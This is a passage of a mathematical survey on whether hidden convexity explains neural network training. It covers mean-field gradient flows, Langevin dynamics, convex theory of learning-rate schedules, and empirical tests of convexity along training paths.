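Training proceeds in stages, each of which minimises the loss plus $\|f-f_0\|^2/(2\tau)$, where $f_0$ is the function at the start of the stage. If $\tau$ is small enough, the solution stays near $f_0$, where the surface is nearly flat. Zheng and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this objective is strongly convex along the shortest paths within the surface, so the flow converges exponentially to the stage's minimum. The network can have any fixed width, and its features can change.

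But the conditions exclude most ordinary networks. $J^\top J$ must be invertible, which the rescaling symmetry rules out for $f=aw$. The proof that the solution stays nearby also requires that all weights outside a small ball around the current ones give clearly different functions. The reordering symmetry rules this out for any network with two different neurons in the same layer. Zheng and colleagues call the condition plausible away from such symmetries. Restricting the analysis to one ordering of the neurons might fix this problem, because a continuous path can't jump to a reordered copy.

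The overall guarantee also assumes that, in every stage, the best function the network can produce is close to the best function of any kind. If this holds and the loss is strongly convex in function space, training ends near the global minimum. However, this assumption already excludes the main danger of a non-convex realisable set, which is that the network runs out of useful directions before it fits the data.

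## Gradient descent on a distribution over neurons

A wide network can avoid the lazy regime if we divide its output by the number of neurons instead of its square root. Let

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Phi(u_j,x),$$

where $u_j$ contains all the weights of neuron $j$ and $\Phi(u_j,x)$ is its contribution, for example $\alpha_j\max(0,w_j\cdot x)$. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that puts mass $1/m$ at each $u_j$. The training objective depends on the weights only through $\mu$:

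$$F(\mu)=\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\Big(\int\Phi(u,x_i)\,d\mu(u),\,y_i\Big)+\int R(u)\,d\mu(u),$$

where $R(u)$ is the penalty on a single neuron. As in the static problem over measures, $F$ is convex in $\mu$.

Each neuron has an effect of order $1/m$ on the output, so we multiply the speed of gradient flow by $m$. Neuron $j$ then moves according to

$$\frac{du_j}{dt}=-\nabla U_\mu(u_j), \qquad U_\mu(u)=\sum_{i=1}^n\ell'(f(x_i),y_i)\,\Phi(u,x_i)+R(u).$$

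The function $U_\mu(u)$ is the rate at which the objective changes when we add a little mass at $u$. All neurons follow the negative gradient of this same function, which changes as they move.

In terms of the distribution, the equation is $\partial_t\mu_t=\nabla\cdot(\mu_t\nabla U_{\mu_t})$. Mass flows continuously, so it cannot disappear in one place and reappear in another. This is a Wasserstein gradient flow, which is steepest descent when the distance between two distributions is $W_2$, the square root of the smallest possible mean squared distance that mass moves in turning one into the other. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, compare the underlying transport problem to reshaping a pile of earth with as little effort as possible.

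Chizat and Bach (2018) prove in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* that this description becomes exact for any fixed training time as the width grows. If the initial distributions of ever wider networks converge to some $\mu_0$, their gradient flows converge to the Wasserstein gradient flow that starts at $\mu_0$, which is called the mean-field limit.

### Mixture convexity and displacement convexity

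Two natural paths connect a distribution $\mu$ to another distribution $\nu$. The mixture path is $(1-t)\mu+t\nu$, which gradually removes mass from some places and adds it in others. The transport path matches starting points to end points so that the mean squared distance is smallest, and moves each piece of mass in a straight line at constant speed. Mixture convexity means that $F$ is convex along mixture paths, and displacement convexity means that it is convex along transport paths.

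The earlier example with one data point shows the difference. The input is 1, the target is 2, and every neuron has outer weight 1, so the loss is $\tfrac12\big(2-\int\max(0,w)\,d\mu(w)\big)^2$. Suppose all neurons start at $w=-1$, where the loss is 2. The loss is minimized when they are all at $w=2$.

| Fraction $t$ of the path | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss along the mixture path | 2 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0 |
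| Loss along the transport path | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Along the mixture path, the loss is $2(1-t)^2$, which is convex and decreases from the start. Along the transport path, all neurons are at $-1+3t$, and the loss stays at 2 until they reach zero at $t=1/3$. The chord's height there is $4/3$, so the loss lies above the chord and is not convex along this path. Transporting a single point mass just moves the weight, so we recover the original non-convex loss.

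Gradient descent moves mass, so displacement convexity would guarantee that it reaches the optimum. Mixture convexity only lets us recognise an optimum, because it implies that $\mu$ is globally optimal exactly when $U_\mu$ takes its lowest value wherever $\mu$ has mass. The flow stops whenever the slope of $U_\mu$ is zero wherever $\mu$ has mass, which is a much weaker condition. For example, with all neurons at $-1$, $U_\mu(w)=-2\max(0,w)$. This is flat at $-1$ but lower at every positive $w$, so the flow is stuck although the distribution is not optimal.

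### Escaping from distributions that are not optimal

Chizat and Bach overcome this with two conditions:

- **Homogeneity.** Scaling a neuron's weights by $s>0$ scales both its contribution and its penalty by $s^2$, as with a ReLU neuron under weight decay.
- **Coverage.** The initial distribution covers every direction in the space of a neuron's weights, for example by being spread over a whole sphere around the origin.

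Under these conditions and some technical ones, they prove that if the Wasserstein gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. For bounded activation functions such as the sigmoid, only the outer weight has to scale in this way, and training can start with all outer weights at zero and inner weights that cover the whole space.

Homogeneity helps because it lets mass grow without moving. Scaling up a ReLU neuron has the same effect as putting more mass at its direction in the static problem. By homogeneity, $u\cdot\nabla U_\mu(u)=2U_\mu(u)$, so along the flow

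$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|u\|^2=-2\,U_\mu(u).$$

A neuron therefore grows wherever $U_\mu$ is negative. In the two-point example with targets 1 and 2 and $\beta=0.5$, the bad minimum had no neuron active at the input 1. A neuron placed there with both weights equal to $\epsilon$ has $U_\mu=-1.5\,\epsilon^2$, and its weights grow like $e^{1.5t}$ while the errors stay roughly constant. Because growth is proportional to size, a neuron with zero weights stays at zero, so the initial distribution has to cover all directions.

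Suppose, for contradiction, that the flow converges to a distribution that is not optimal. By convexity, the landscape of this distribution is negative in some directions. Late in training the landscape hardly changes, so neurons in a suitable part of this negative region keep moving downhill and cannot leave it. That part always contains some mass, because a distribution that covers all directions still covers them after a continuous flow. The neurons there grow forever, so the mean squared size of the weights tends to infinity, which contradicts convergence.

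The theorem concerns infinitely wide networks and gives no convergence rate. It assumes that the flow converges, which Chizat and Bach could not prove. They also need a regularity condition that is generally hard to check, because a flat boundary could let neurons leave the region. For the ReLU, the kink prevents them from defining the flow in the usual weights, so they fix the sign of each neuron's output and replace each inner weight by a signed square. This leaves the set of functions unchanged but alters the training dynamics.

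### Activation functions without exact scaling

Many modern networks use smooth relatives of the ReLU, such as GELU and SiLU, which scale like the ReLU only when the weights are large. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, extend the escape argument to these activation functions and to networks with several outputs. An escape region for a non-optimal distribution is a set of weights from which neurons keep growing as long as the current distribution stays close to the non-optimal one. The core of the argument is a short theorem for networks without a penalty: if every non-optimal distribution has an escape region, and the initial distribution has mass everywhere, the flow can converge only to a global minimum.

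Constructing such regions is the hard part. With one output, the sign of the outer weight determines which way the inner weights move. With several, the outer weights form a vector that can turn away from the useful direction while the inner weights are still moving. Petit and colleagues give two constructions that handle this:

- For activation functions that behave like the ReLU at large weights, the region lies far from the origin. In their application to two-layer networks, this requires inputs with a continuous density, which excludes a finite training set.
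- The other construction keeps the inner weights near a preferred point for each direction of the outer weights. It allows finite data but requires a non-degeneracy condition on the landscape of the supposed limit.

They also correct Chizat and Bach's proof for bounded activation functions by adding an assumption that holds in the examples they study. They allow Gaussian initial weights, whereas the earlier theory required some weights to be bounded. The results also cover a single softmax attention layer with infinitely many heads, provided that training treats the product of the key and query matrices as one matrix. All these theorems still assume that the flow converges.

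### Adding noise

We can also make mass reach every region by adding noise to the gradient steps:

$$u_j\;\leftarrow\;u_j-\eta\,\nabla U_\mu(u_j)+\sqrt{2\eta\tau}\;z_j,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $z_j$ is a standard Gaussian vector and the temperature $\tau$ sets the strength of the noise. In the limit of many neurons and small steps, this becomes mean-field Langevin dynamics, which is the Wasserstein gradient flow of

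$$F_\tau(\mu)=F(\mu)+\tau\int\mu\log\mu.$$

The new term is the negative entropy, which favours spread-out distributions. It makes the minimiser $\mu^*$ unique, with a positive density everywhere. The distribution over a finite network's neurons has no density, so $\mu^*$ is no longer the sparse solution of the static problem.

*Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki, 2022) and *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Chizat, 2022) independently proved that the dynamics converge exponentially fast. Both proofs compare $\mu$ with $\nu_\mu\propto e^{-U_\mu/\tau}$, the distribution the neurons would approach if the landscape $U_\mu$ stayed fixed. The two distributions are equal at the optimum, where $\mu^*=\nu_{\mu^*}$.

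The main assumption is a log-Sobolev inequality. It requires a constant $\rho>0$ such that, for every landscape $U_\mu$, the distribution $\nu=\nu_\mu$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\nu)\le\frac1{2\rho}\int\Big\|\nabla\log\frac q\nu\Big\|^2dq \quad\text{for all } q,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The integral measures how fast noisy gradient descent on a frozen landscape brings $q$ closer to $\nu$, so the inequality rules out being far from $\nu$ while making almost no progress. Separate peaks make $\rho$ small. Let $\nu$ be the average of two Gaussian densities with standard deviation 1, centred at $-6$ and $6$, and let $q$ be just the left one. The divergence is $\log2$, but the integral is only about $10^{-7}$, so $\rho$ is below $10^{-7}$.

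The convergence proof takes three steps:

1. Along the dynamics, $F_\tau$ falls at the rate $\tau^2\int\|\nabla\log(\mu_t/\nu_{\mu_t})\|^2\,d\mu_t$.
2. By the log-Sobolev inequality, this rate is at least $2\rho\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_t\|\nu_{\mu_t})$.
3. Mixture convexity gives $F(\mu)-F(\mu^*)\le\int U_\mu\,d(\mu-\mu^*)$. Adding the entropy terms yields $F_\tau(\mu)-F_\tau(\mu^*)\le\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\nu_\mu)$.

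Together, these steps give

$$F_\tau(\mu_t)-F_\tau(\mu^*)\le e^{-2\tau\rho t}\,\big(F_\tau(\mu_0)-F_\tau(\mu^*)\big).$$

The proof uses mixture convexity only in step 3, to bound the distance to the optimal value. It doesn't require $F$ to be convex along the path the neurons take.

### The cost of low noise

Earlier proofs of exponential convergence needed strong noise or regularisation. The new theorem holds at every temperature, but the rate can become extremely small. For the logistic loss, neurons whose contribution never exceeds $K$ in absolute value, and the penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|u\|^2$, Chizat proves that $\rho\ge\tfrac\lambda\tau e^{-2K/\tau}$. The guaranteed rate is therefore $2\lambda e^{-2K/\tau}$. With $K=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, this gives:

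| Temperature $\tau$ | Guaranteed rate | Time to halve the excess objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 26 |
| 0.1 | $4\cdot10^{-10}$ | $1.7\cdot10^9$ |
| 0.01 | $3\cdot10^{-88}$ | $2.5\cdot10^{87}$ |

These are worst-case guarantees, and actual training may be much faster. The guarantees are useful only when the data have little influence on the neurons. Without data, weight decay and noise would produce a Gaussian distribution of weights. The data can change the relative probability of two neurons from its Gaussian value by at most a factor of $e^{2K/\tau}$, the same factor that slows the guaranteed convergence. For $K=1$, this factor is about 7 at $\tau=1$ and about 500 million at $\tau=0.1$.

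Gradually lowering the temperature eventually removes the entropy term, but the process is slow. Chizat proves that with $\tau$ proportional to $1/\log t$, the original objective comes within a constant times $\log\log t/\log t$ of its minimum. This expression only falls from 0.19 to 0.12 between $t=10^6$ and $t=10^{12}$. Faster cooling does not work in general, because it can leave neurons trapped in a local minimum when they don't interact. Chizat nevertheless lowered the temperature like $1/t$ in an experiment on matching a distribution of ten points with 50 particles. This consistently gave better results than noiseless descent, which got stuck in poorer local minima.

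The explicit bound doesn't cover ordinary two-layer networks because the product of an outer weight and an activation is unbounded, and the ReLU's kink is another obstacle. Chizat also warns that the entropy term may harm the network's predictions.

### A model with displacement convexity

The loss does become displacement convex in one special model. Javanmard, Mondelli and Montanari (2019), in *Analysis of a Two-Layer Neural Network via Displacement Convexity*, study networks whose neurons are bumps of width $\delta$ and fixed height, so training only moves their centres. The inputs are uniform on a convex region and the target function $g$ is strongly concave.

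Expanding the squared loss gives a term that depends on how much pairs of bumps overlap. The overlap is largest when two centres coincide and zero when they are far apart. A non-negative function of the distance with this shape cannot be convex, so the loss is not displacement convex for any $\delta>0$. It is still convex along mixtures, because the overlap term is the integral of a square.

As the bumps become narrower, the network's output approaches the density $\mu$ of the centres, and the loss approaches a multiple of

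$$\int(g-\mu)^2=\int g^2-2\int g\,\mu+\int\mu^2.$$

Both terms that depend on $\mu$ are displacement convex. The function $-2g$ is convex in position, and $-2\int g\,\mu$ is its average over neurons. For example, $\int\mu^2$ equals $1/L$ when $\mu$ is uniform on an interval of length $L$. Along a transport path between two such densities, $L$ changes linearly, so $1/L$ is convex along the path.

If $g$ is $\alpha$-strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards at a rate of at least $\alpha$ in every direction, the limiting loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\alpha t}$. Javanmard and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent follows this rate up to an error that vanishes as the number of neurons grows and the step size and bump width shrink. They expect the loss of a finite network to have many local minima that gradient descent bypasses. They deliberately leave trainable outer weights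 out of their model, because fitting those alone would be a convex problem.

### Rates without noise

In *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026) obtain convergence rates for losses that are convex along mixtures but typically not along transport paths. They assume that some distribution $\nu$ over neurons generates the targets, so the squared loss measures how far $\mu$ is from $\nu$. In their basic model, neurons are points on a torus and the loss is a weighted sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of $\mu-\nu$, with weight $(2\pi|k|)^{-2s}$ at frequency $k$. A larger $s$ makes the loss less sensitive to fine detail in $\mu-\nu$.

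The speed of convergence depends on $s$. If $\nu$ is uniform and $\mu$ is close to it, the coefficient at frequency $k$ shrinks at the rate $(2\pi|k|)^{2-2s}$. For $s=1$, all coefficients shrink equally fast. In this case, if the initial and target densities are at least $\alpha>0$ everywhere, the square root of the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$, even if the initial density is far from the target. For $s=2$, a component with ten times the frequency takes 100 times as long to shrink by the same factor. The corresponding theorem for $s>1$ guarantees only that the loss falls as a power of $1/t$, and only for smooth densities that start close enough to the target.

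Two-layer ReLU networks whose inputs are uniform on a sphere in $d+1$ dimensions behave like the case $s=(d+3)/2$. If the initial density has $\gamma$ derivatives and the target density has one more, the loss falls at least as fast as $t^{-(\gamma+s)/(s-1)}$, up to a constant. With $\gamma=5$, this rate is $t^{-7}$ for two inputs and $t^{-2.2}$ for ten. The result assumes unlimited data, positive outer weights, symmetric densities that are positive everywhere and a small initial loss. The spurious minima that Safran and Shamir found in finite networks suggest that some condition on the starting point may be necessary. But training always converged in the one-dimensional experiments of Chizat and colleagues, which included ReLU networks with 800 neurons.

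### Finite networks and finite steps

Petit and colleagues derive a guarantee for finite width from their theorem. If the mean-field flow converges, then for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a width above which gradient flow ends within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal loss. They don't say how large this width is. Covering all directions in $d$ dimensions to a fixed accuracy takes a number of neurons exponential in $d$. With weight decay, reaching the exact optimum can also take exponentially many neurons, as Boursier and colleagues showed for orthogonal inputs.

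Small experiments gave much better results. Chizat and Bach trained ReLU networks on targets generated by a four-neuron network. Training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. On several synthetic problems, gradient descent needed only slightly more neurons than the simplest optimal network. Fixing the neurons on a grid and training only the outer weights, which is a convex problem, required far more neurons.

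Gradient descent needs fewer neurons to stay close to its mean-field limit for a while than to reach the optimum. Javanmard and colleagues cite a result that, under smoothness conditions, it stays close once there are more neurons than input dimensions. For their own model, they could not say how the error depends on the number of neurons, the step size or the bump width, but the predicted rate agreed very well with simulations.

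The theory of finite networks is more developed for noisy training. With $m$ neurons, the noisy gradient flow samples from a density over all the weights proportional to $e^{-mF(\mu)/\tau}$, where $\mu$ is the distribution of those $m$ neurons. This density resembles a Bayesian posterior and need not be log-concave. Chewi, Nitanda and Zhang (2024), in *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality*, prove that the density satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality whose constant doesn't depend on the number of neurons, assuming mixture convexity and some smoothness and structural conditions. *Large-scale concentration and relaxation for mean-field Langevin particle systems* (2025) explains that such an inequality implies that the distribution of the finite network's weights converges exponentially fast to this density. The guaranteed rate therefore doesn't slow as neurons are added.

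Low noise still makes the log-Sobolev constant small. If the neurons don't interact, the density is a product with one factor per neuron, and its constant is that of a single neuron, however small. *Equivalence between N-particle log-Sobolev inequalities and non-linear Łojasiewicz inequalities* (2026) connects the descriptions by finitely many neurons and by a distribution over neurons, for a class of mean-field systems. A Łojasiewicz inequality gives a minimum rate at which the objective falls when it is a given distance from its optimal value, as in the three-step proof above.

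Real training also takes finite steps. Nitanda and colleagues prove a convergence rate for noisy gradient descent with finite steps, still with infinitely many neurons. They also show that $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\nu_\mu)$ equals the duality gap of the training problem, which can be used to check how close training is to the optimum. *Tuning-Free Sampling via Optimization on the Space of Probability Measures* (Sharrock and Nemeth, 2025) gives a method that chooses the step size automatically and nearly matches the best fixed step size in experiments. The method's guarantees assume displacement convexity, which neural networks generally lack.

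### More than two layers

In a deeper network, a weight between two hidden layers belongs to a pair of neurons, so a single distribution over neurons no longer describes the network. According to Petit and colleagues, rigorous mean-field limits for such networks exist but require more elaborate families of interacting random fields.

The global convergence results cited for deeper models rely on strong assumptions. For a type of recurrent network, Agazzi and colleagues prove that the expected squared loss tends to zero, but they assume that the weights converge in the mean-field limit. Another result establishes convergence for a model with infinitely many attention heads and infinite depth when the initial loss is small. Depth can also slow training in ways that width-based arguments don't address. Even in a linear network with one neuron per layer, gradient descent from standard random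 weights can take time exponential in the number of layers.

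## How much of real training hidden convexity explains

The convergence theorems so far depend on infinite width, fixed features, added noise or special models. To explain ordinary training by hidden convexity, one needs four premises:

1. The loss is convex in the network's outputs.
2. Wide networks can produce a nearly convex set of outputs.
3. Gradient descent on the weights benefits from this convexity.
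4. The networks people actually train are in a regime where all this holds.

Convexity in the outputs is the easy part, since it holds for the squared loss and for cross-entropy, the usual loss of language models.

Near-convexity of the realisable set is much harder to defend for large language models. In a two-layer network, having as many neurons as training examples is enough for near-convexity, but language models can have far more training outputs than weights. In *ScheduleFree+*, Defazio (2026) trained a model with 500 million weights on 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The set of output lists this model can produce has dimension at most 500 million, in a space of at least 500 billion dimensions. If the set were convex, it would lie in a flat subspace of dimension at most 500 million, and a linear model with 500 million fixed features could match anything the model does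 on the training data. Exact convexity would therefore rule out feature learning at this scale. Approximate convexity is still possible, as Maurey's lemma shows for two-layer networks with limited outer weights, but that result doesn't cover transformers.

### Learning-rate schedules

The best evidence that real training resembles convex optimisation comes from learning-rate schedules, which set the step size during training. In the warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD), the step size rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls to zero in a final cooldown. The loss typically falls slowly in the constant phase and sharply in the cooldown.

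Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared such loss curves with a 2023 theorem by Defazio and colleagues about SGD on a convex loss $L$. Let $\eta_t$ be the step size at step $t$ and $D$ the distance from the initial weights to a minimiser $w^*$, and suppose the mean squared length of the gradients never exceeds $G^2$. With $S_k=\sum_{t=k}^T\eta_t$ and $Q_k=\sum_{t=k}^T\eta_t^2$, the expected loss after $T$ steps satisfies

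$$\mathbb E\,L(w_T)-L(w^*)\le\frac{D^2}{2S_1}+\frac{G^2}{2}\left[\frac{Q_1}{S_1}+\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_k}{S_{k+1}}\,\frac{Q_k}{S_k}\right].$$

The first term shrinks as the steps add up and the weights cover the distance $D$. The rest reflects noise and kinks, which keep the weights bouncing around the minimum. Small steps at the end reduce the bouncing.

With the best peak step size for each schedule, the bound is a multiple of $DG/\sqrt T$. Formulas from Schaipp and colleagues and from Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, give these multiples for 50,000 steps:

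| Schedule | Multiple of $DG/\sqrt T$ |
|---|---|
| Constant | 3.52 |
| WSD with a cooldown of 20% | 2.16 |
| Cosine | 2.06 |
| Linear decay | 2.00 |

The bound, plotted over time, closely resembles the validation loss of a 210-million-parameter language model trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay. The sudden drop during the cooldown also matches. Schaipp and colleagues found the same drop in a convex problem with only two variables, so it doesn't require any special property of language models.

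They also used the theorem to choose step sizes:

- **Extending a run.** To continue a run of 50,000 steps to 100,000 or 200,000, the theory recommends lowering the constant step size to 52.5% or 37.5% of its original value. This improved the final loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the step size unchanged. Without the change, the same improvement would have taken 6% to 7% more training.
- **Switching schedules.** The theory predicts that the best peak step size for linear decay is about twice that for WSD with a 20% cooldown. Experiments with a 124-million-parameter model matched this almost perfectly.

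Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain why the theory fits so well. The theory is about SGD on convex functions, but they trained non-convex models with AdamW.

### Forecasting whole training runs

Bu, Xu and Mao treat $D$, $G$ and the limiting loss as constants to be fitted. They fitted the formula to the first half of training runs with several schedules and optimisers, and it predicted the second half well after a short initial period. For the final loss, the theory predicts a limit plus a constant times $1/\sqrt T$, provided the peak step size is also proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. This prediction held for runs about 80 times as long, and models 70 times as large, as those used to set the constants or step sizes. But because the constants are fitted, they need not equal a real distance or gradient length, so a good fit tests only the shape of the curve.

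Defazio replaced the schedule with an average of the weights over the whole run. The loss of the averaged weights closely followed $a/\sqrt{t+b}+c$. In the run of 500 billion tokens, fitting this formula to the losses between 5% and 15% of training predicted nearly all of the remaining curve. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) similarly uses convex theory to derive how many examples each step should process.

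Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, in *Universal scaling law*. They forecast the loss curve of MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from much smaller models and its own first three checkpoints, all saved before training was 23% complete. Their forecast of the final loss was within 0.3% of the actual value.

This accuracy is weaker evidence for convexity than it may seem, because the forecast of the final loss relies on a power law in computing effort that Microsoft had fitted separately. Convex theory for one model doesn't predict how the loss depends on model size. It contributes mainly to the shape of the loss curve and the choice of step sizes. Bu, Han and colleagues also find that accuracy on language tests and the size of the weights follow the same curves across model sizes. The convex theorem doesn't bound either quantity, so these shared curves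 need not come from convexity.

### Measuring convexity along the training path

The schedule theorem assumes convexity in the weights, whereas hidden convexity concerns other variables. No theorem in the literature on convex reformulations derives one from the other for ordinary networks. Global convexity in the weights is also impossible because of the reordering symmetry. Bu, Xu and Mao point out, however, that the analysis needs much less. It is enough that on the path of training

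$$L(w_t)-L(w_s)\le\nabla L(w_t)\cdot(w_t-w_s)$$

for any two points of the path, and likewise with $w^*$ in place of $w_s$.

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, tested the inequality with $w^*$ taken from the end of a previous run. They summed each side over the new run and divided the right-hand total by the left-hand total. For a convex loss, this ratio is at least 1. A smaller positive ratio still allows a convergence proof, but the bound is worse by the same factor.

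| Task | Ratio |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | Above 1 with AdamW, above 0.5 with SGD |
| BERT language model | Between 0.1 and 1 |
| GPT-2 language model | Negative |
| ImageNet images | Similar lack of convexity |

The negative ratio for GPT-2 complicates the convex explanation, because Bu, Xu and Mao's formula fits GPT-2 training well, though on different data. However, Tran and colleagues found that the GPT-2 loss was convex on average between consecutive steps. The loss can therefore look convex locally along the training path even when the gradient is a poor guide to a distant solution.

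Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, report more favourable results for a language model with 160 million parameters and a small image network. They used the end of training as $w^*$ and found that $\nabla L(w_t)\cdot(w_t-w^*)$ was almost always positive. But this test is easy to pass. Under gradient flow that ends at $w^*$,

$$\int\nabla L(w_t)\cdot(w_t-w^*)\,dt=\tfrac12\|w_0-w^*\|^2,$$

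so the quantity is positive on average for every loss, convex or not. The choice of $w^*$ may also explain part of the disagreement with Tran and colleagues.

Averaging the weights is another test of convexity, because on a convex loss, the loss at the average of several weight vectors is at most the average of their losses. Defazio reports that with ordinary training methods, averaging the weights over the whole run gives terrible and sometimes infinite losses. His method works because it evaluates each gradient at a point weighted mostly toward the running average. This keeps the path in a region where averaging works, so the convex-looking curve depends on the algorithm as well as the loss.

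### The straight line from initial to final weights

A convex loss never rises along the straight line from a starting point to a global minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues observed in 2014 that neural network losses often behave this way too. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, connect this behavior to convexity in function space. As the weights move along the line, the network's outputs trace a curve. If the curve were straight, a convex loss would fall steadily along it. For the squared loss, they prove that the loss still falls steadily if the curve ends at the targets and turns by less than 90° in total.

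The property held for most architectures and data sets tested, but not for all training methods. Among small image classifiers that fitted their data, no network trained by SGD with a step size of at most 0.03 violated it, while 71% of those trained with a step size of 1 did. With Adam, batch normalisation and a step size of at least 0.03, all of them violated it. These networks reached a low loss without much difficulty, so the property is not necessary for successful training. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) also finds that the property isn't universal.

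The loss can fall steadily along the straight line from the initial to the final weights without being convex. A convex loss that ends at zero must fall by at least half by the midpoint. In a five-layer network with no biases and initial weights close to zero, the weights at the midpoint are about half their final values. The outputs are then about $2^{-5}$, or 3%, of their final values, so about 94% of the squared loss remains. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) shows that biases can cause a similar plateau, because they dominate the output while the other weights are still small.

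Lucas and colleagues also found that the loss fell steadily from unrelated starting points to the same solution. But they found the usual barriers between different solutions, and a convex loss would have no such barriers.

### Fixed kernels and trained networks

Fixed-kernel theory gives the clearest proof that gradient descent can benefit from convexity in the outputs. But the lazy networks of Chizat and colleagues were far less accurate than ordinary ones. Lucas and colleagues cite Fort and colleagues (2020), who found that the kernel of an ordinary network changes quickly early in training and much more slowly later. This would help explain why training looks more convex after an initial period. But by then the network has learned some of its features, and fixed-kernel theory leaves out feature learning.

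Fixed features can work well if ordinary non-convex training has produced them first, as in Feng and Pilanci's experiments with a frozen language model.

### The edge of stability

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on a quadratic loss multiplies the error in the direction of largest curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, so it diverges if $\lambda>2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that when full-batch gradient descent trains a neural network, the largest curvature, or sharpness, typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. The loss fluctuates from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability.

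When a model multiplies two weights, training can avoid divergence by reaching a fit with low enough sharpness. For the loss $\tfrac12(aw-2)^2$, the sharpness at a perfect fit is $a^2+w^2$. With step size $\eta=0.4$, the sharpness limit for stability is $2/\eta=5$. The fit $a=4$, $w=0.5$ has sharpness 16.25 and is unstable, while $a=w=\sqrt2$ has sharpness 4 and is stable. Both fits have the same product, so the convex problem over the product does not show which one gradient descent can settle at.

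Later work describes the average path of the oscillating weights with a differential equation. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) develops one such equation, central flow, which holds the sharpness at $2/\eta$ once it gets there. *Edge Flow* (2026) models the size of the oscillations separately. In its model, the sharpness overshoots $2/\eta$ and then settles back, as it does in actual training. In tests on a convolutional network, both equations tracked gradient descent closely. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) attempts to bring such descriptions together.

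The edge of stability is compatible with convexity, but it contradicts fixed-kernel theory, because a fixed kernel would keep the sharpness constant for the squared loss. For example, the convex function $\sqrt{1+w^2}$ has curvature 1 at its minimum. A step size of $\eta=3$ is too large for that curvature, but gradient descent ends up jumping between about $-1.12$ and $1.12$ instead of diverging. The schedule theorem is also compatible with high sharpness, because it limits the size of the gradients rather than the curvature.

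In language models, the curvature changes considerably during training. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) finds that in a 70-million-parameter model it first falls and then rises. The switch happens at the same loss for different step sizes and initialisations, after about 20% of the total reduction in loss. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) also finds that the landscape becomes flatter early on. If the step size rises too quickly in this phase, the loss spikes and then stalls. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports the opposite order along the direction in which the weights move, with the landscape sharpening until progress slows and flattening afterwards. All three results are hard to reconcile with a fixed quadratic.

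### Sudden drops in the loss

Gradient flow on a convex loss can slow down but never speed up. The loss falls at the rate $\|\nabla L\|^2$, and with $H$ for the Hessian,

$$\frac{d^2L}{dt^2}=2\,\nabla L^\top H\,\nabla L\ge0.$$

The same holds for a fixed kernel and a loss that is convex in the outputs. So if the loss plateaus and then suddenly drops, training is not following either kind of convex flow, unless the step size has changed, as it does in the WSD cooldown.

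The product of two equal weights with target 2 behaves in this non-convex way, although the loss is convex in the product. If the product starts at $10^{-6}$, the loss starts at 2, is still 1.71 after 3 units of time, and falls to 0.07 after 4.

Sudden changes in test performance are weaker evidence against convexity. In grokking, which *From Approximation to Emergence* discusses for tasks such as modular addition, a network fits its training data early but predicts new examples correctly only much later. A convex training loss wouldn't rule this out, because even with a fixed kernel, a network can quickly learn the parts of the target that dominate the training loss and only slowly learn a small part that matters for new examples.

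### Explanations that do not need convexity

Training can reach a low loss on a non-convex landscape if most of the obstacles are saddles that are easy to leave, rather than bad local minima. Bu, Xu and Mao cite measurements in which the Hessian has many large negative eigenvalues at initialisation, but these soon shrink towards zero. Training may therefore start by leaving saddles and look convex only afterwards. This explains how training avoids getting stuck, but it doesn't predict the loss curves for different schedules.

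**Local conditions.** Suppose that for some constants $\mu,M>0$,

$$\nabla L(w)\cdot(w-w^*)\ge\mu\|w-w^*\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \|\nabla L(w)\|\le M\|w-w^*\|$$

along the path. With step size $\mu/M^2$, each step then multiplies the squared distance to $w^*$ by at most $1-\mu^2/M^2$. Non-convex functions can satisfy both conditions. One is $w^2+3\sin^2w$, which has negative curvature at $\pi/2$ but no stationary point except its minimum at zero. *No Wrong Turns* (2023) measured the corresponding quantities in neural networks and found stable patterns, from which it also derives learning-rate schedules. Good predictions about schedules therefore don't require convexity. But if $w^*$ is the end of the same run, the positive average that gradient flow guarantees makes this evidence less impressive too.

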